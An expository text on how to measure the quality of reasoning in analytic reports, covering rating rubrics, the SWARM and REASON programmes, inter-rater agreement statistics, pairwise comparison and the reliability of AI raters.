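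The improvement in agreement is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers chose the 13 reports because students had agreed about them least in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would have tended to rise even without practice. The students who practised together also then scored the same report. If one group had settled on lenient standards and another on strict ones, the intraclass correlation would have risen even if all the reports were equally good, because scores would have agreed within groups and differed between them.

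The correlation with the experts is better evidence, because the experts had no part in these groups. It's imprecise, though. With only 13 reports, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. If we take the estimates at face value and correct for measurement error in both sets of scores (the experts' own intraclass correlation was 0.79), we get

0.61 / √(0.61 × 0.79) ≈ 0.88

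On that estimate, the students and the experts were judging nearly the same quality, but that quality may have included clear writing as well as reasoning. The experts had marked work professionally for "general clarity of presentation", and if both groups preferred clear prose, that would partly explain why their scores agreed.

Practice helped students agree more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially about sources, logic and accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues suggest more specific training or clearer guidelines. The difference may also arise because a rater can see whether a report has a section on alternatives, but has to work through the argument to find out whether it is sound. If so, practice may have partly taught the students to look for the same visible features.

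All the reports date from 2017, before chatbots could write such reports, so the correlation with expert judgement may be weaker for AI-assisted reports. The experiments also leave open whether highly rated reports are more accurate.

### Looking for flaws instead of virtues

With the Rating Scale, a report starts from zero and earns credit for each good quality. Van Gelder points out that this takes a lot of work. To judge whether the analyst has dealt properly with alternatives, a rater has to think of the alternatives, work out how likely they are and then see what the report has missed, which can be as hard as writing the report.

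Van Gelder thinks the Rating Scale gives novices too little guidance and experts needless work. He suggests starting from full marks and subtracting some for each problem. An experienced reader may spot the serious problems quickly, much as a fire captain can judge a building safe because nothing looks wrong, while a new recruit has to go through a checklist.

His group turned the idea into the Reasoning Stress Test, in which raters look for particular types of flaw. They consider an analysis well reasoned if its arguments establish its conclusion. In the wheat-price paragraph, a rater would only have to notice that 12 per cent is less than a quarter. The neat probability range would not offset that flaw.

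One drawback is that raters ignore good qualities that would earn points on the Rating Scale. An analyst could also avoid flaws by saying very little. "The ban may end this year if conditions allow" contains no bad inference, but it is useless to a minister. And a rater who sees only the report may not notice what its author left out. In the consultants' brand case, the details that changed the answer were in the interviews, so a recommendation that ignored those details could look sound to anyone who hadn't read the interviews.

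The Melbourne group randomly assigned volunteers to learn either the Stress Test or the Rating Scale, then gave them fictional intelligence reports to evaluate. The main aim was to see which method better helps people tell well-reasoned reports from poorly reasoned ones. The group doesn't appear to have published the results, so the case for the Stress Test is still mostly theoretical.

### Student rubrics and counting arguments

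Universities have similar rubrics for students. The Critical Thinking VALUE rubric of the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) has five criteria: how a student explains the issue, uses evidence, considers context and assumptions, takes a position and draws conclusions. Its four levels run from "benchmark" to "capstone" and follow a student's progress through a degree, whereas the Rating Scale's levels describe a finished report. The VALUE rubric has no separate criterion for stating how likely a conclusion is, so a rater using it could overlook the unsupported "very likely" in the analyst's first draft.

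Researchers can reduce the need for such broad judgements by counting arguments. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments on how people reason about social and political issues. In seven of them, students wrote down their thoughts before and after a course. Two judges, who couldn't tell which answers came from before the course, counted the arguments for the student's own side and for the other side, and rated their quality. The judges' counts correlated 0.70 for the student's own side and 0.93 for the other side.

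In another of the experiments, 20 high-school students came up with an average of only 0.7 arguments against their own position. An interviewer then gave them general prompts that contained no information about the issue, and they added an average of 4.9 more. Evidently they could have thought of more opposing arguments earlier but hadn't tried. Even so, only three of the 20 changed their minds.

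An AI could act as the interviewer by asking the student what someone on the other side would say. If it supplied the arguments instead, the count would rise at least as much without the student having to think of any.

Perkins defends simple counts by arguing that most people's arguments are short and uncomplicated, but concedes that counting would be simplistic for the intricate arguments in a philosophy journal. That defence is weaker for essays written with AI, since a chatbot can easily produce a long list of arguments on both sides. Counting also wouldn't catch the analyst's mistake about wheat prices, because a judge would record it as one more argument for her side.

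### The SWARM trial

The SWARM team had written its reports on a platform meant to help groups reason better. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the platform through a programme called CREATE, which IARPA says combined crowdsourcing with structured techniques for analysis. People on the platform first write their own reports. They then comment on and edit each other's reports and rate them from 0 to 100, and the group develops the one with the highest average rating into a joint report.

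*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) describes a large trial of the platform with professional analysts. It compares reports that groups of analysts wrote on the platform with reports that analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. On average, the platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning (Cohen's *d*). If scores in both conditions were normally distributed with the same spread, the average platform report would score higher than about 91 per cent of the reports produced with normal methods.

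This is a very large effect, but the trial tested the platform as a whole. The platform combined group work, new software and a technique called "Contending Analyses", so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers describe it as early support for the idea.

The scoring may matter too. SWARM added up ratings from the Rating Scale in several of its research exercises. That scale gives credit for analysing alternatives, and a technique built around competing analyses should produce many alternatives. This improves the reasoning if the alternatives affect the conclusion, but raters who check only whether alternatives are present would give credit either way.

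The result also covers only people's performance while using the platform, so it doesn't show whether they reason better without it. But it does suggest a harder test for AI tools: a fair trial would compare AI comments with comments from colleagues as well as with no comments, because a ministry that wants better reports could give its analysts an AI or have them review each other's drafts.

### REASON

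In 2021 IARPA asked researchers how to measure reasoning in reports on real, complex issues, including those where nobody may ever learn the truth. It wanted to know how well raters agreed, how long their training took, and how each method separated the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing.

IARPA then launched a programme to improve analysts' drafts with AI. Its *REASON* page compares the planned software to an automated grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. The analyst still writes the report. The software gives her comments that point out evidence she hasn't used and the strengths and weaknesses of her argument, much as the grain analyst's AI did.

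IARPA wanted systems that could distinguish apparent strengths from real ones. When several prospective bidders asked what this meant, IARPA gave as examples "the difference between being well-written and being well-reasoned" and the difference between being persuasive and being well-reasoned. It gave the same answer to a bidder who asked how the government would define real and apparent strengths objectively. These are the right distinctions, and the consultants' brand case shows why they matter, but IARPA's answer doesn't explain how to score them.

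IARPA planned to have an independent team test each part of the software. For evidence, a system could list up to eight items from a large collection of documents, and would score higher if it put the most relevant ones first and avoided repetition. For reasoning, it could list up to eight strengths and weaknesses, which the testers would compare with their own list, and they would also accept valid points they had missed.

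Each of the programme's two phases was to end with a "final exam" in which people worked individually on reports. They could ask for comments, revise the draft and ask for more. Raters would then score the finished reports on six of the nine standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. Leaving out relevance, changes since earlier reports and visuals makes the score a closer measure of reasoning, and reports wouldn't lose marks for lacking a chart. But if raters scored each standard from 0 to 3 and added the scores, a report with a fatal error in logic could still get 15 out of 18.

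The exam would measure only assisted performance. Developers who know the six standards could also build software that recommends whatever raters look for, such as a sentence on alternatives. The SWARM trial may have had the same problem. To guard against this, testers could give people drafts with known errors and count how many remain in the finished reports. Adding a sentence on alternatives wouldn't fix an error like the analyst's claim about wheat prices.

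IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) introduced the programme and warned that there was "no guarantee of success". DefenseScoop reported that the phases would last 24 and 18 months. Since proposals were due in May 2023, the work could not have finished before November 2026. IARPA listed no results on the programme's page in February 2026 and doesn't appear to have published any since, so there is no public evidence yet on whether the comments lead to better-reasoned reports.

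## Agreement between raters

Two people who rate the paragraph about wheat prices may well disagree. One might notice that 12 per cent is less than a quarter and rate the logic Poor, while the other misses this and rates it Good. The analyst's score then depends partly on who reads her report, and anyone who uses the score needs to know how much.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

*Percentage agreement* is the share of works that two raters put in the same category. Suppose two raters sort two sets of 100 reports into "sound" and "flawed". Their percentage agreement is 92% for both sets, but the second set contains many more flawed reports.

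| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 90 | 46 |
| Both say flawed | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first rater says flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Some of this agreement would happen even if nobody read the reports. In the first set, each rater calls 94 reports sound and 6 flawed. If they handed out those labels at random, they would both say "sound" for 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4 per cent, and both say "flawed" for 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

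kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, for the first set and (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84 for the second. The values differ because random labels would produce about 11 disagreements in the first set and 50 in the second. The raters had 8 in each set, which is far fewer than 50 but not many fewer than 11.

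*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which two examiners checked dogs' eyes and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88 per cent), but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all of them. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes failed, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

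Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* cites Kilem Gwet's objection that the proportions of ratings in each category are a poor guide to how often raters would agree by chance. One alternative, the *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa*, ignores those proportions and equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. It gives 0.84 for both sets of reports. But random ratings can also score highly on it, since two raters who each called 94 per cent of the reports sound at random would get 0.77.

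The low kappa in the first set matters to a ministry that wants to catch bad reports, because the raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 reports that at least one of them called flawed. Kappa can still be high when most works get the same rating. About nine in ten of the dogs' right eyes passed, but the examiners disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each category separately, alongside kappa. For "flawed", this is twice the number of reports that both raters called flawed, divided by the total number of times the two raters used the label. It is 4/12, or 33 per cent, in the first set and 92 per cent in the second.

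### Weighted kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for a scale from Poor (0) to Excellent (3). *Weighted kappa* penalises larger disagreements more. If the penalty is the squared difference between the ratings, it is 1 for Poor against Fair and 9 for Poor against Excellent.

Both kinds of kappa are for two raters who have rated all the same works. *Krippendorff's alpha* has neither restriction. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

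alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more than they would by chance. Alpha also depends on how the researcher chooses to measure disagreement. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as quantities with equal steps between them. It is higher for ranks and quantities because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values.

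The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between works. It suits numerical scores, such as rubric totals. Researchers who use it have to make two choices.

A *single* intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) gives the reliability of one rater's scores, whereas an *average* ICC gives the reliability of the mean score from several raters, which is higher because their errors partly cancel out. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, explains that the choice depends on which scores the researchers analyse. If three people score a fifth of the essays as a check and one person scores the rest, the single ICC applies, even if the average ICC is high.

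The other choice is between *consistency* and *absolute agreement*. Suppose one rater gives three reports 60, 70 and 80, and a harsher one gives them 50, 60 and 70. The second rater is always 10 points lower, so the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC treats that difference as error and is only 0.67. Consistency is enough if both raters score every report and the researcher only compares reports with each other. Absolute agreement is the right standard if different reports go to different raters, or if there is a pass mark. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC shows that some raters are systematically harsher than others.

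| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Alongside another measure, never alone |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories in no order |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing ratings |
| ICC | Two or more raters, numerical scores |

Researchers often label agreement scores "fair" or "excellent" according to published cut-offs. Under one common set, a kappa of 0.29 is "fair" and 0.84 is "almost perfect". Krippendorff has suggested drawing firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67. Hallgren notes that Krippendorff based these limits on his own work in content analysis and accepts that the right standard varies with the research question.

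The ICC also depends on how much the works differ. Hallgren gives the example of raters who agree well about the empathy of a varied group of therapists, but poorly about a highly trained group who nearly all deserve a 4 or 5 out of 5. AI help could lower the ICC in the same way. Suppose rater error and the true quality of unaided reports each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ICC for one rater is then 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. If AI help makes the reports more similar in quality, so that the standard deviation of true quality falls to 5 points, the ICC falls to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, even though rater error hasn't changed.

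Pooling assisted and unaided reports can hide poor agreement within each group. If raters could not tell reports within a group apart, but scored every assisted report about 20 points higher, the pooled ICC would still be 0.5. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each group separately.

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

The SWARM project at the University of Melbourne ran the most thorough test of how closely people agree when they rate the reasoning in intelligence reports. It hired 15 people with experience of marking essays, who all had, or were studying for, a higher degree in the humanities. Each person scored the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using eight criteria from the US intelligence community's Rating Scale.

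Training took two hours. The raters read the scale and asked questions. Each then scored a sample report alone, groups of three agreed on a score, and the groups discussed their differences until everyone accepted one interpretation. They repeated this with two more samples and scored a fourth alone as a check. Over four supervised days, each rater then scored the 64 reports in a different random order, without discussing them.

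The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.366 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50), so nearly two-thirds of the variation in one trained rater's scores did not come from differences between the reports. Averaging the scores of three raters raised the ICC to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897.

The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

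*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three raters, this is (3 × 0.366) / (1 + 2 × 0.366), or 0.634.

| Raters | Predicted from one rater | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

The close match isn't an independent test of the formula, because the researchers calculated the figures for one rater and for 15 from the same data, and the formula links those two almost by definition. For the smaller groups, they averaged the results from every possible set of raters. The ICC varies a lot from one small set to another, which probably explains why these averages fall a little below the predictions.

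The formula is more useful for planning. With raters like these, a ministry would need 7 per report to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 16 to reach 0.9.

Changing the rubric was easier than adding raters. When the researchers left out the criterion about visual information, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as it would have with twice as many raters. The criterion requires effective visuals "where appropriate", and raters may have disagreed about whether a short report with no charts deserved a low mark or hadn't needed any. The researchers also considered the criterion unimportant to good reasoning, so dropping it probably made the score more valid as well. Dropping the criterion on logic might also improve agreement, but it would make the rubric a worse measure of reasoning.

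In *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019), van Gelder is cautiously encouraged by the result for three raters, since official evaluations also involve three people. But the official raters discuss each report and agree on a rating, whereas the Melbourne researchers averaged independent scores. Discussion might correct oversights, or the group might just adopt the most confident person's rating. Real reports are also harder to judge than answers to self-contained problems, and van Gelder concludes that outsiders don't know how reliable the official ratings are.

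### The cost to a study of AI help

Disagreement between raters makes a real effect of AI harder to detect. Suppose AI raises the true quality of reports by 5 points and true quality has a standard deviation of 10, so the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. Rater error doesn't change the 5 points on average, but it spreads the scores out. With a reliability of 0.366, the standard deviation of the observed scores is 10 / √0.366, or about 16.5 points, and 5 points is then only 0.3 standard deviations. In general,

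observed effect ≈ true effect × √reliability

The table shows how many people each group then needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. It assumes one report per person and raters like those in Melbourne, and uses the same rule as for retests (15.7/*d*² before rounding, with a two-sided 5 per cent test).

| Raters per report | Reliability | Observed effect | People per group | Readings in total |
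|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores | 1 | 0.50 | 63 | – |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.47 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.39 | 103 | 618 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.30 | 172 | 344 |

A study that recruited 63 people per group, assuming perfectly reliable scores, but had only one rater read each report would have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If it found no effect, its authors might wrongly conclude that AI doesn't help.

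Using one rater per report takes the fewest readings but the most participants, so the best design depends on whether readings or participants are harder to get. Professional analysts are scarce, and a ministry with 200 of them would do better to use three raters per report than one. These figures are slightly pessimistic for a study in which every rater scores equal numbers of assisted and unaided reports, because a harsh rater then lowers both groups' averages equally.

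### Why raters disagree

A low agreement coefficient doesn't show why the raters disagreed. One rater may just be harsher than another, which is the easiest problem to detect and correct.

Vague criteria also cause disagreement. One of the Melbourne raters often struggled to choose between Fair and Good, because the guidance distinguished "little" detail from "considerable" detail and many reports had something in between. More precise criteria would help, but they are easiest to write for things a rater can count. Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, distinguish between codes for what a student mentions, such as a class activity, and codes for how far the student has reasoned about it. The second kind needs interpretation and is harder for both people and AI. Webb and colleagues also warn that different agreement coefficients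 can lead to different conclusions about the same coding scheme, so they use several and discuss individual disagreements.

Raters who understand a criterion can also disagree about what matters. Under the Rating Scale's guidance, raters should not mark reports on writing style, but one Melbourne rater, who also worked as an editor, objected that wording and punctuation can change what an argument means. Since the scale has no weights, raters may have applied their own.

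Finally, some work is hard to judge without background knowledge. A student in one of the courses that Webb and colleagues studied wrote about giving first aid to Leah, who had eaten bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange used as the patient in a class exercise, but an outside rater would not. Similarly, a rater who knows the grain trade might see that the analyst has ignored an obvious alternative, while another rater finds nothing missing.

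Experts have these disagreements too. In *Unjournal data update*, Reinstein (2025) analysed 95 expert evaluations of 49 research papers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 for overall quality and 0.54 for methods, but only 0.31 for "logic and communication". That criterion asks whether the logical steps are correct and whether the writing is easy to follow, so two experts could agree on both questions and still give different scores. The analysis is preliminary, and the papers were mostly good, which would lower alpha.

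### Training and statistical adjustment

Rater training mainly clarifies vague criteria. Raters score the same practice reports alone, compare their scores, settle what the criteria mean and try again on new reports. Hallgren advises setting a minimum level of agreement in advance and not starting on the real material until the raters have reached it. After that they should work alone, because scores that raters have discussed are no longer independent.

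There is little evidence on how well training works. In the two London experiments by Marcoci and colleagues, the average gap between two students' total scores for the same report was 5.6 points out of 24 without group practice and 4.1 points with it. The researchers say that practice made a negligible difference to the reliability of students working alone. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in reliability for three raters from 0.29 to 0.61, which by the Spearman–Brown formula would correspond to a rise from about 0.12 to 0.34 for one rater. But the confidence intervals for both three-rater figures include zero, so the experiments don't settle whether practice improved reliability. After 45 minutes of group practice, agreement between three students was almost the same as after two hours of training in Melbourne, although the raters and reports were different.

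*Generalizability theory* helps researchers decide where to spend their effort. It divides the variation in scores into more parts than the ICC does. Suppose the ministry wants to measure analysts, not single reports, and finds that the variance in scores has three parts:

- 30 from lasting differences between analysts
- 30 from how well each analyst happens to do on a particular question
- 40 from disagreement between raters.

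The ministry can get ten readings per analyst. If ten raters read one report, the reliability is 30 / (30 + 30 + 40/10), or 0.47. If each analyst instead writes five reports on different questions, and two different raters read each one, the reliability rises to 30 / (30 + 30/5 + 40/10), or 0.75. The five reports average out how much an analyst's performance varies from question to question, which extra raters on a single report can't do.

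Estimating the parts takes a lot of data. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* applies the theory to people in groups and finds in simulations that too few raters is the main source of error in the estimates. It recommends assigning each rater only some of the material so that more raters can take part.

A *many-facet Rasch model* corrects for harsh and lenient raters. It treats the chance of each rating as the result of several influences. For a report that is going to get either Fair or Good, the model is

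log(chance of Good / chance of Fair) = quality of report − difficulty of criterion − severity of rater − threshold between Fair and Good

If the right-hand side is 1, the chance of Good is 73 per cent. With a rater who is one unit harsher, it falls to 50 per cent. The model estimates each rater's severity and can then adjust the scores of people whose reports went to harsh raters. This works only if the raters' workloads overlap, because otherwise the model can't separate the harshness of a rater from the quality of the reports that rater received. The model also assumes that a rater is equally harsh towards everyone. A rater who is harsh only towards reports that sound like AI breaks that assumption, though a researcher can look for such patterns in the ratings that fit the model badly.

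### Raters who agree and are wrong

All the agreement coefficients compare raters with each other rather than with the truth. Reinstein notes that two evaluators may agree because they share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the variance in one rater's scores comes from the quality of the reasoning, 30 per cent from polished prose that all the raters like, and 40 per cent from random error. The ICC includes the shared preference for polish as a real difference between reports, so it is 0.6 for one rater and 0.96 for the average of 15. Yet reasoning accounts for less than half of the variance in that average, because adding raters reduces only the errors they don't share. An AI rater may likewise agree with people because it has the same preferences, rather than because it judges reasoning well.

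More participants wouldn't help either. A larger study would only estimate the shared bonus for style more precisely and report it as better reasoning.

The Melbourne researchers asked raters how useful the Rating Scale was for separating the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing. Of the 14 who answered, 8 chose "fairly useful", 4 "somewhat useful" and 2 "only slightly useful". These answers are only impressions, and planting known errors would be a better check, because even perfect agreement about coherence would not have revealed the wrong advice in the consultants' brand case.

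### Hiding which reports had AI help

If raters know which reports had AI help, their opinions of AI may affect their scores. Differing opinions will show up as disagreement between raters, but a shared opinion will bias the comparison without lowering any agreement coefficient. Researchers should therefore remove names, dates and any mention of AI from the reports, mix the two kinds together and give every rater some of each.

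Even when raters aren't told which reports had AI help, the style may reveal it. Researchers can check this by asking raters to guess after they have finished scoring. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. Better guesses are harder to interpret, because raters' suspicions may have influenced their scores, or they may have guessed "AI" because a report was well argued.

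To measure the effect of raters' beliefs, researchers could label some reports "written with AI" at random, whatever their real origin. Any difference in scores between labelled and unlabelled reports of the same kind would then come from the label. An editor could remove the separate effect of style by rewriting all the reports, assisted and unaided, in the same plain style before anyone rates them, provided that experts confirm the arguments haven't changed.

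## Pairwise comparison and AI raters

A harsh rater and a lenient one may give the grain analyst's report very different marks and still agree that it is better reasoned than her colleague's. Pairwise comparison, which education researchers call *comparative judgement*, makes use of this agreement. Raters see two reports and pick the better one, without having to decide where Fair ends and Good begins. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in 1927, and schools and researchers have since used the method to mark essays.

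### From choices to a scale

Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each report a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose 30 raters compare each pair among three reports. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two-thirds, and 4/(4 + 1) equals four-fifths. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Researchers often report the logarithms of the strengths, here about 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which puts A as far above B as B is above C.

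Real choices rarely fit so neatly. If A had beaten C only 18 times, no set of strengths would match all three results. The best-fitting strengths would give A a 59 per cent chance of beating B, compared with 67 per cent in the raters' choices, and a 68 per cent chance of beating C, compared with 60 per cent.

Counting wins works about as well as the model when raters have compared every pair. When they have compared only some pairs, a report may have won often because it was compared with weak reports, and the model accounts for this. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which the two methods gave almost identical results with all the comparisons, but the model did slightly better with a subset.

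The scale has no zero, so all three reports might be bad. Scores from separate exercises aren't comparable, so to find out whether the analyst improved between March and April, raters would have to compare her reports from both months with each other, or with the same set of other reports.

### The forced-choice studies

If people can recognise good reasoning, they should tend to prefer arguments for right answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested this with material from the SWARM project in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. Teams of volunteers had 48 hours to solve problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and photographs whose location they had to work out. They wrote 279 rationales, averaging 162 words. Raters then read a problem and two teams' rationales, and chose the team that had justified its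 answer better. The researchers didn't tell the raters which answers were right.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 218 people recruited online | 6 people who had taught logic |
| Problems | 17 | 9 |
| Chose the more accurate side | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Agreed with another rater on the same pair | 70.58% | 80.98% |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

Guessing would give 50 per cent for both accuracy and agreement. The gap between novices and experts exists partly because the experts judged only the problems closest to their own field. On the nine problems that both groups judged, with slightly different scoring, novices chose the more accurate side 66 per cent of the time and experts 76 per cent.

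This is criterion evidence that the choices of untrained raters track something connected with truth. But these are averages, and accuracy varied widely between problems. Novices were right 98 per cent of the time on one pattern puzzle but only 36 per cent on one critical-reasoning problem, which is worse than guessing. Experts were right 44 per cent of the time on a probability problem that hardly any team had solved.

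In that problem, 20 of the 100 people in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B have a flying licence. Someone picked at random has no licence, and the teams had to say how likely it was that this person belonged to group A. One rationale correctly gives the chance as 80/120, or 67 per cent, based on a count of the people without licences, 80 in A and 40 in B. Another sets out Bayes' theorem in symbols but gives the chance for someone who *has* a licence, which is 25 per cent. A rater impressed by the notation would pick the wrong rationale.

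Raters may also have relied on length. Longer rationales tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.27), and the novices' choices were only slightly more correlated with accuracy (0.34). For the experts, the correlation was 0.41. The researchers also built a statistical model to predict the novices' choices from the wording of the rationales, and it needed only two features: comparisons with past cases ("last", "average", "more than") and words that add further reasons ("additionally"). Length and these two kinds of wording are probably weaker signs of accuracy in AI-assisted work.

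The studies also can't show how well people judge reasoning about questions with no known answer. A rater who solves the logic puzzle can pick the team that got the same answer without assessing either argument, which isn't possible with a forecast about a grain ban. Most of the problems also came with all the information needed to solve them, so good reasoning and right answers go together more often than they do in a ministry's work. The 74.4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often experts would pick the better of two intelligence reports.

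### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair among *n* reports takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choices, which is 4,950 for 100 reports. Marcoci and colleagues tried to reduce this number by sorting. Raters compare a new report with one from the middle of the ranking, then with one from the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until they find its place.

Sorting assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This held for 90 per cent of sets of three among the experts but only 74 per cent among the novices. One bad early choice can also send a report into the wrong half. When a single rater made each choice, the sorted ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 (novices) or 0.47 (experts) with the ranking from everyone's choices on every pair. With three novices per choice the correlation was 0.91, and with two experts it was 0.94.

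For 100 reports, sorting with three novices takes a total of about 1,993 judgements. That is 60 per cent fewer than having one novice compare every pair, which gave a similar correlation (0.92). For 1,000 reports, the total falls from 499,500 to about 29,897. However, these correlations measure only how much of the full ranking is lost by sorting, because the full ranking came from the same people's choices. A new group of raters might rank the reports differently.

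### Pairwise comparison and rubrics

Pairwise comparison looks better than a rubric in a recent experiment with 51 practising lawyers, but the length of the answers complicates the result. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using instructions about qualities such as depth, precision and clarity of reasoning. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs.

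When the lawyers compared two answers, they picked the one with the higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time. Their rubric scores put the two answers in the right order only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

However, the better answers were usually longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applies to all the comparisons, the success rate without the contribution of length would be about 56 per cent. Thorough legal work may have to be long, so this may not all be bias. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that pairwise comparison is fast than that it is valid.

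A better rubric might also have improved the results. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.5 judged 136 pairs of comments on student essays in two ways. It agreed with experts on 107 pairs when it chose between the comments directly, and on 125 when it checked each set against yes-or-no criteria specific to that essay. Writers can also use such criteria to see what to fix, which they can't learn from a preference alone.

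### How an AI rater works

The last example used an *AI rater*, a language model that scores or compares people's work. Researchers usually set one up in four steps:

1. They write a prompt containing the task, the rubric and the text, and ask for a score on each criterion with a reason.
2. They add examples that people have already scored, ideally at every level.
3. They run the prompt several times and combine the results. For pairs, they also swap the order of the texts.
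4. They compare the AI's scores with those of trained people, on texts that they did not use as examples.

An AI rater's scores can change with the prompt. *Aligning AI and Human Judgment* (Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on 100 student essays about ethical dilemmas. The prompt with only the rubric gave the least consistent scores. Adding examples helped, but the results depended on which examples the researchers chose. The AI came closest to the human raters when the prompt told it to check its first score against the rubric and revise it. The article gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

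*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a paper at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, gives a more dramatic example. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, scored examples, repeated runs and human oversight, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches, close to agreement between people. When the researchers removed the human oversight and the context in the prompts, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear which mattered more. If the overseers corrected scores during the runs, the higher kappas partly reflect their judgment as well as GPT-4o's.

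A good result with one prompt and one kind of essay doesn't carry over to another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and 55 used language-learning tasks. Even the best results may mainly show that an AI can recognise good grammar and organisation.

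### Automated scoring of critical thinking

Scoring reasoning is harder. In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2026), trained graduate students scored 500 argumentative essays by American school students on six subskills, each with five levels. The researchers then tested several AI raters against these scores.

GPT-5 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 with the rubric alone and 0.54 with examples. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.61 after the researchers trained it on some of the human scores. The table shows how closely this model agreed with people on each subskill and, for comparison, how closely four of the human raters agreed with each other on a small practice batch.

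| Subskill | AI and people | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesising multiple sources | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Using facts and opinions | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.38 | 0.75 |
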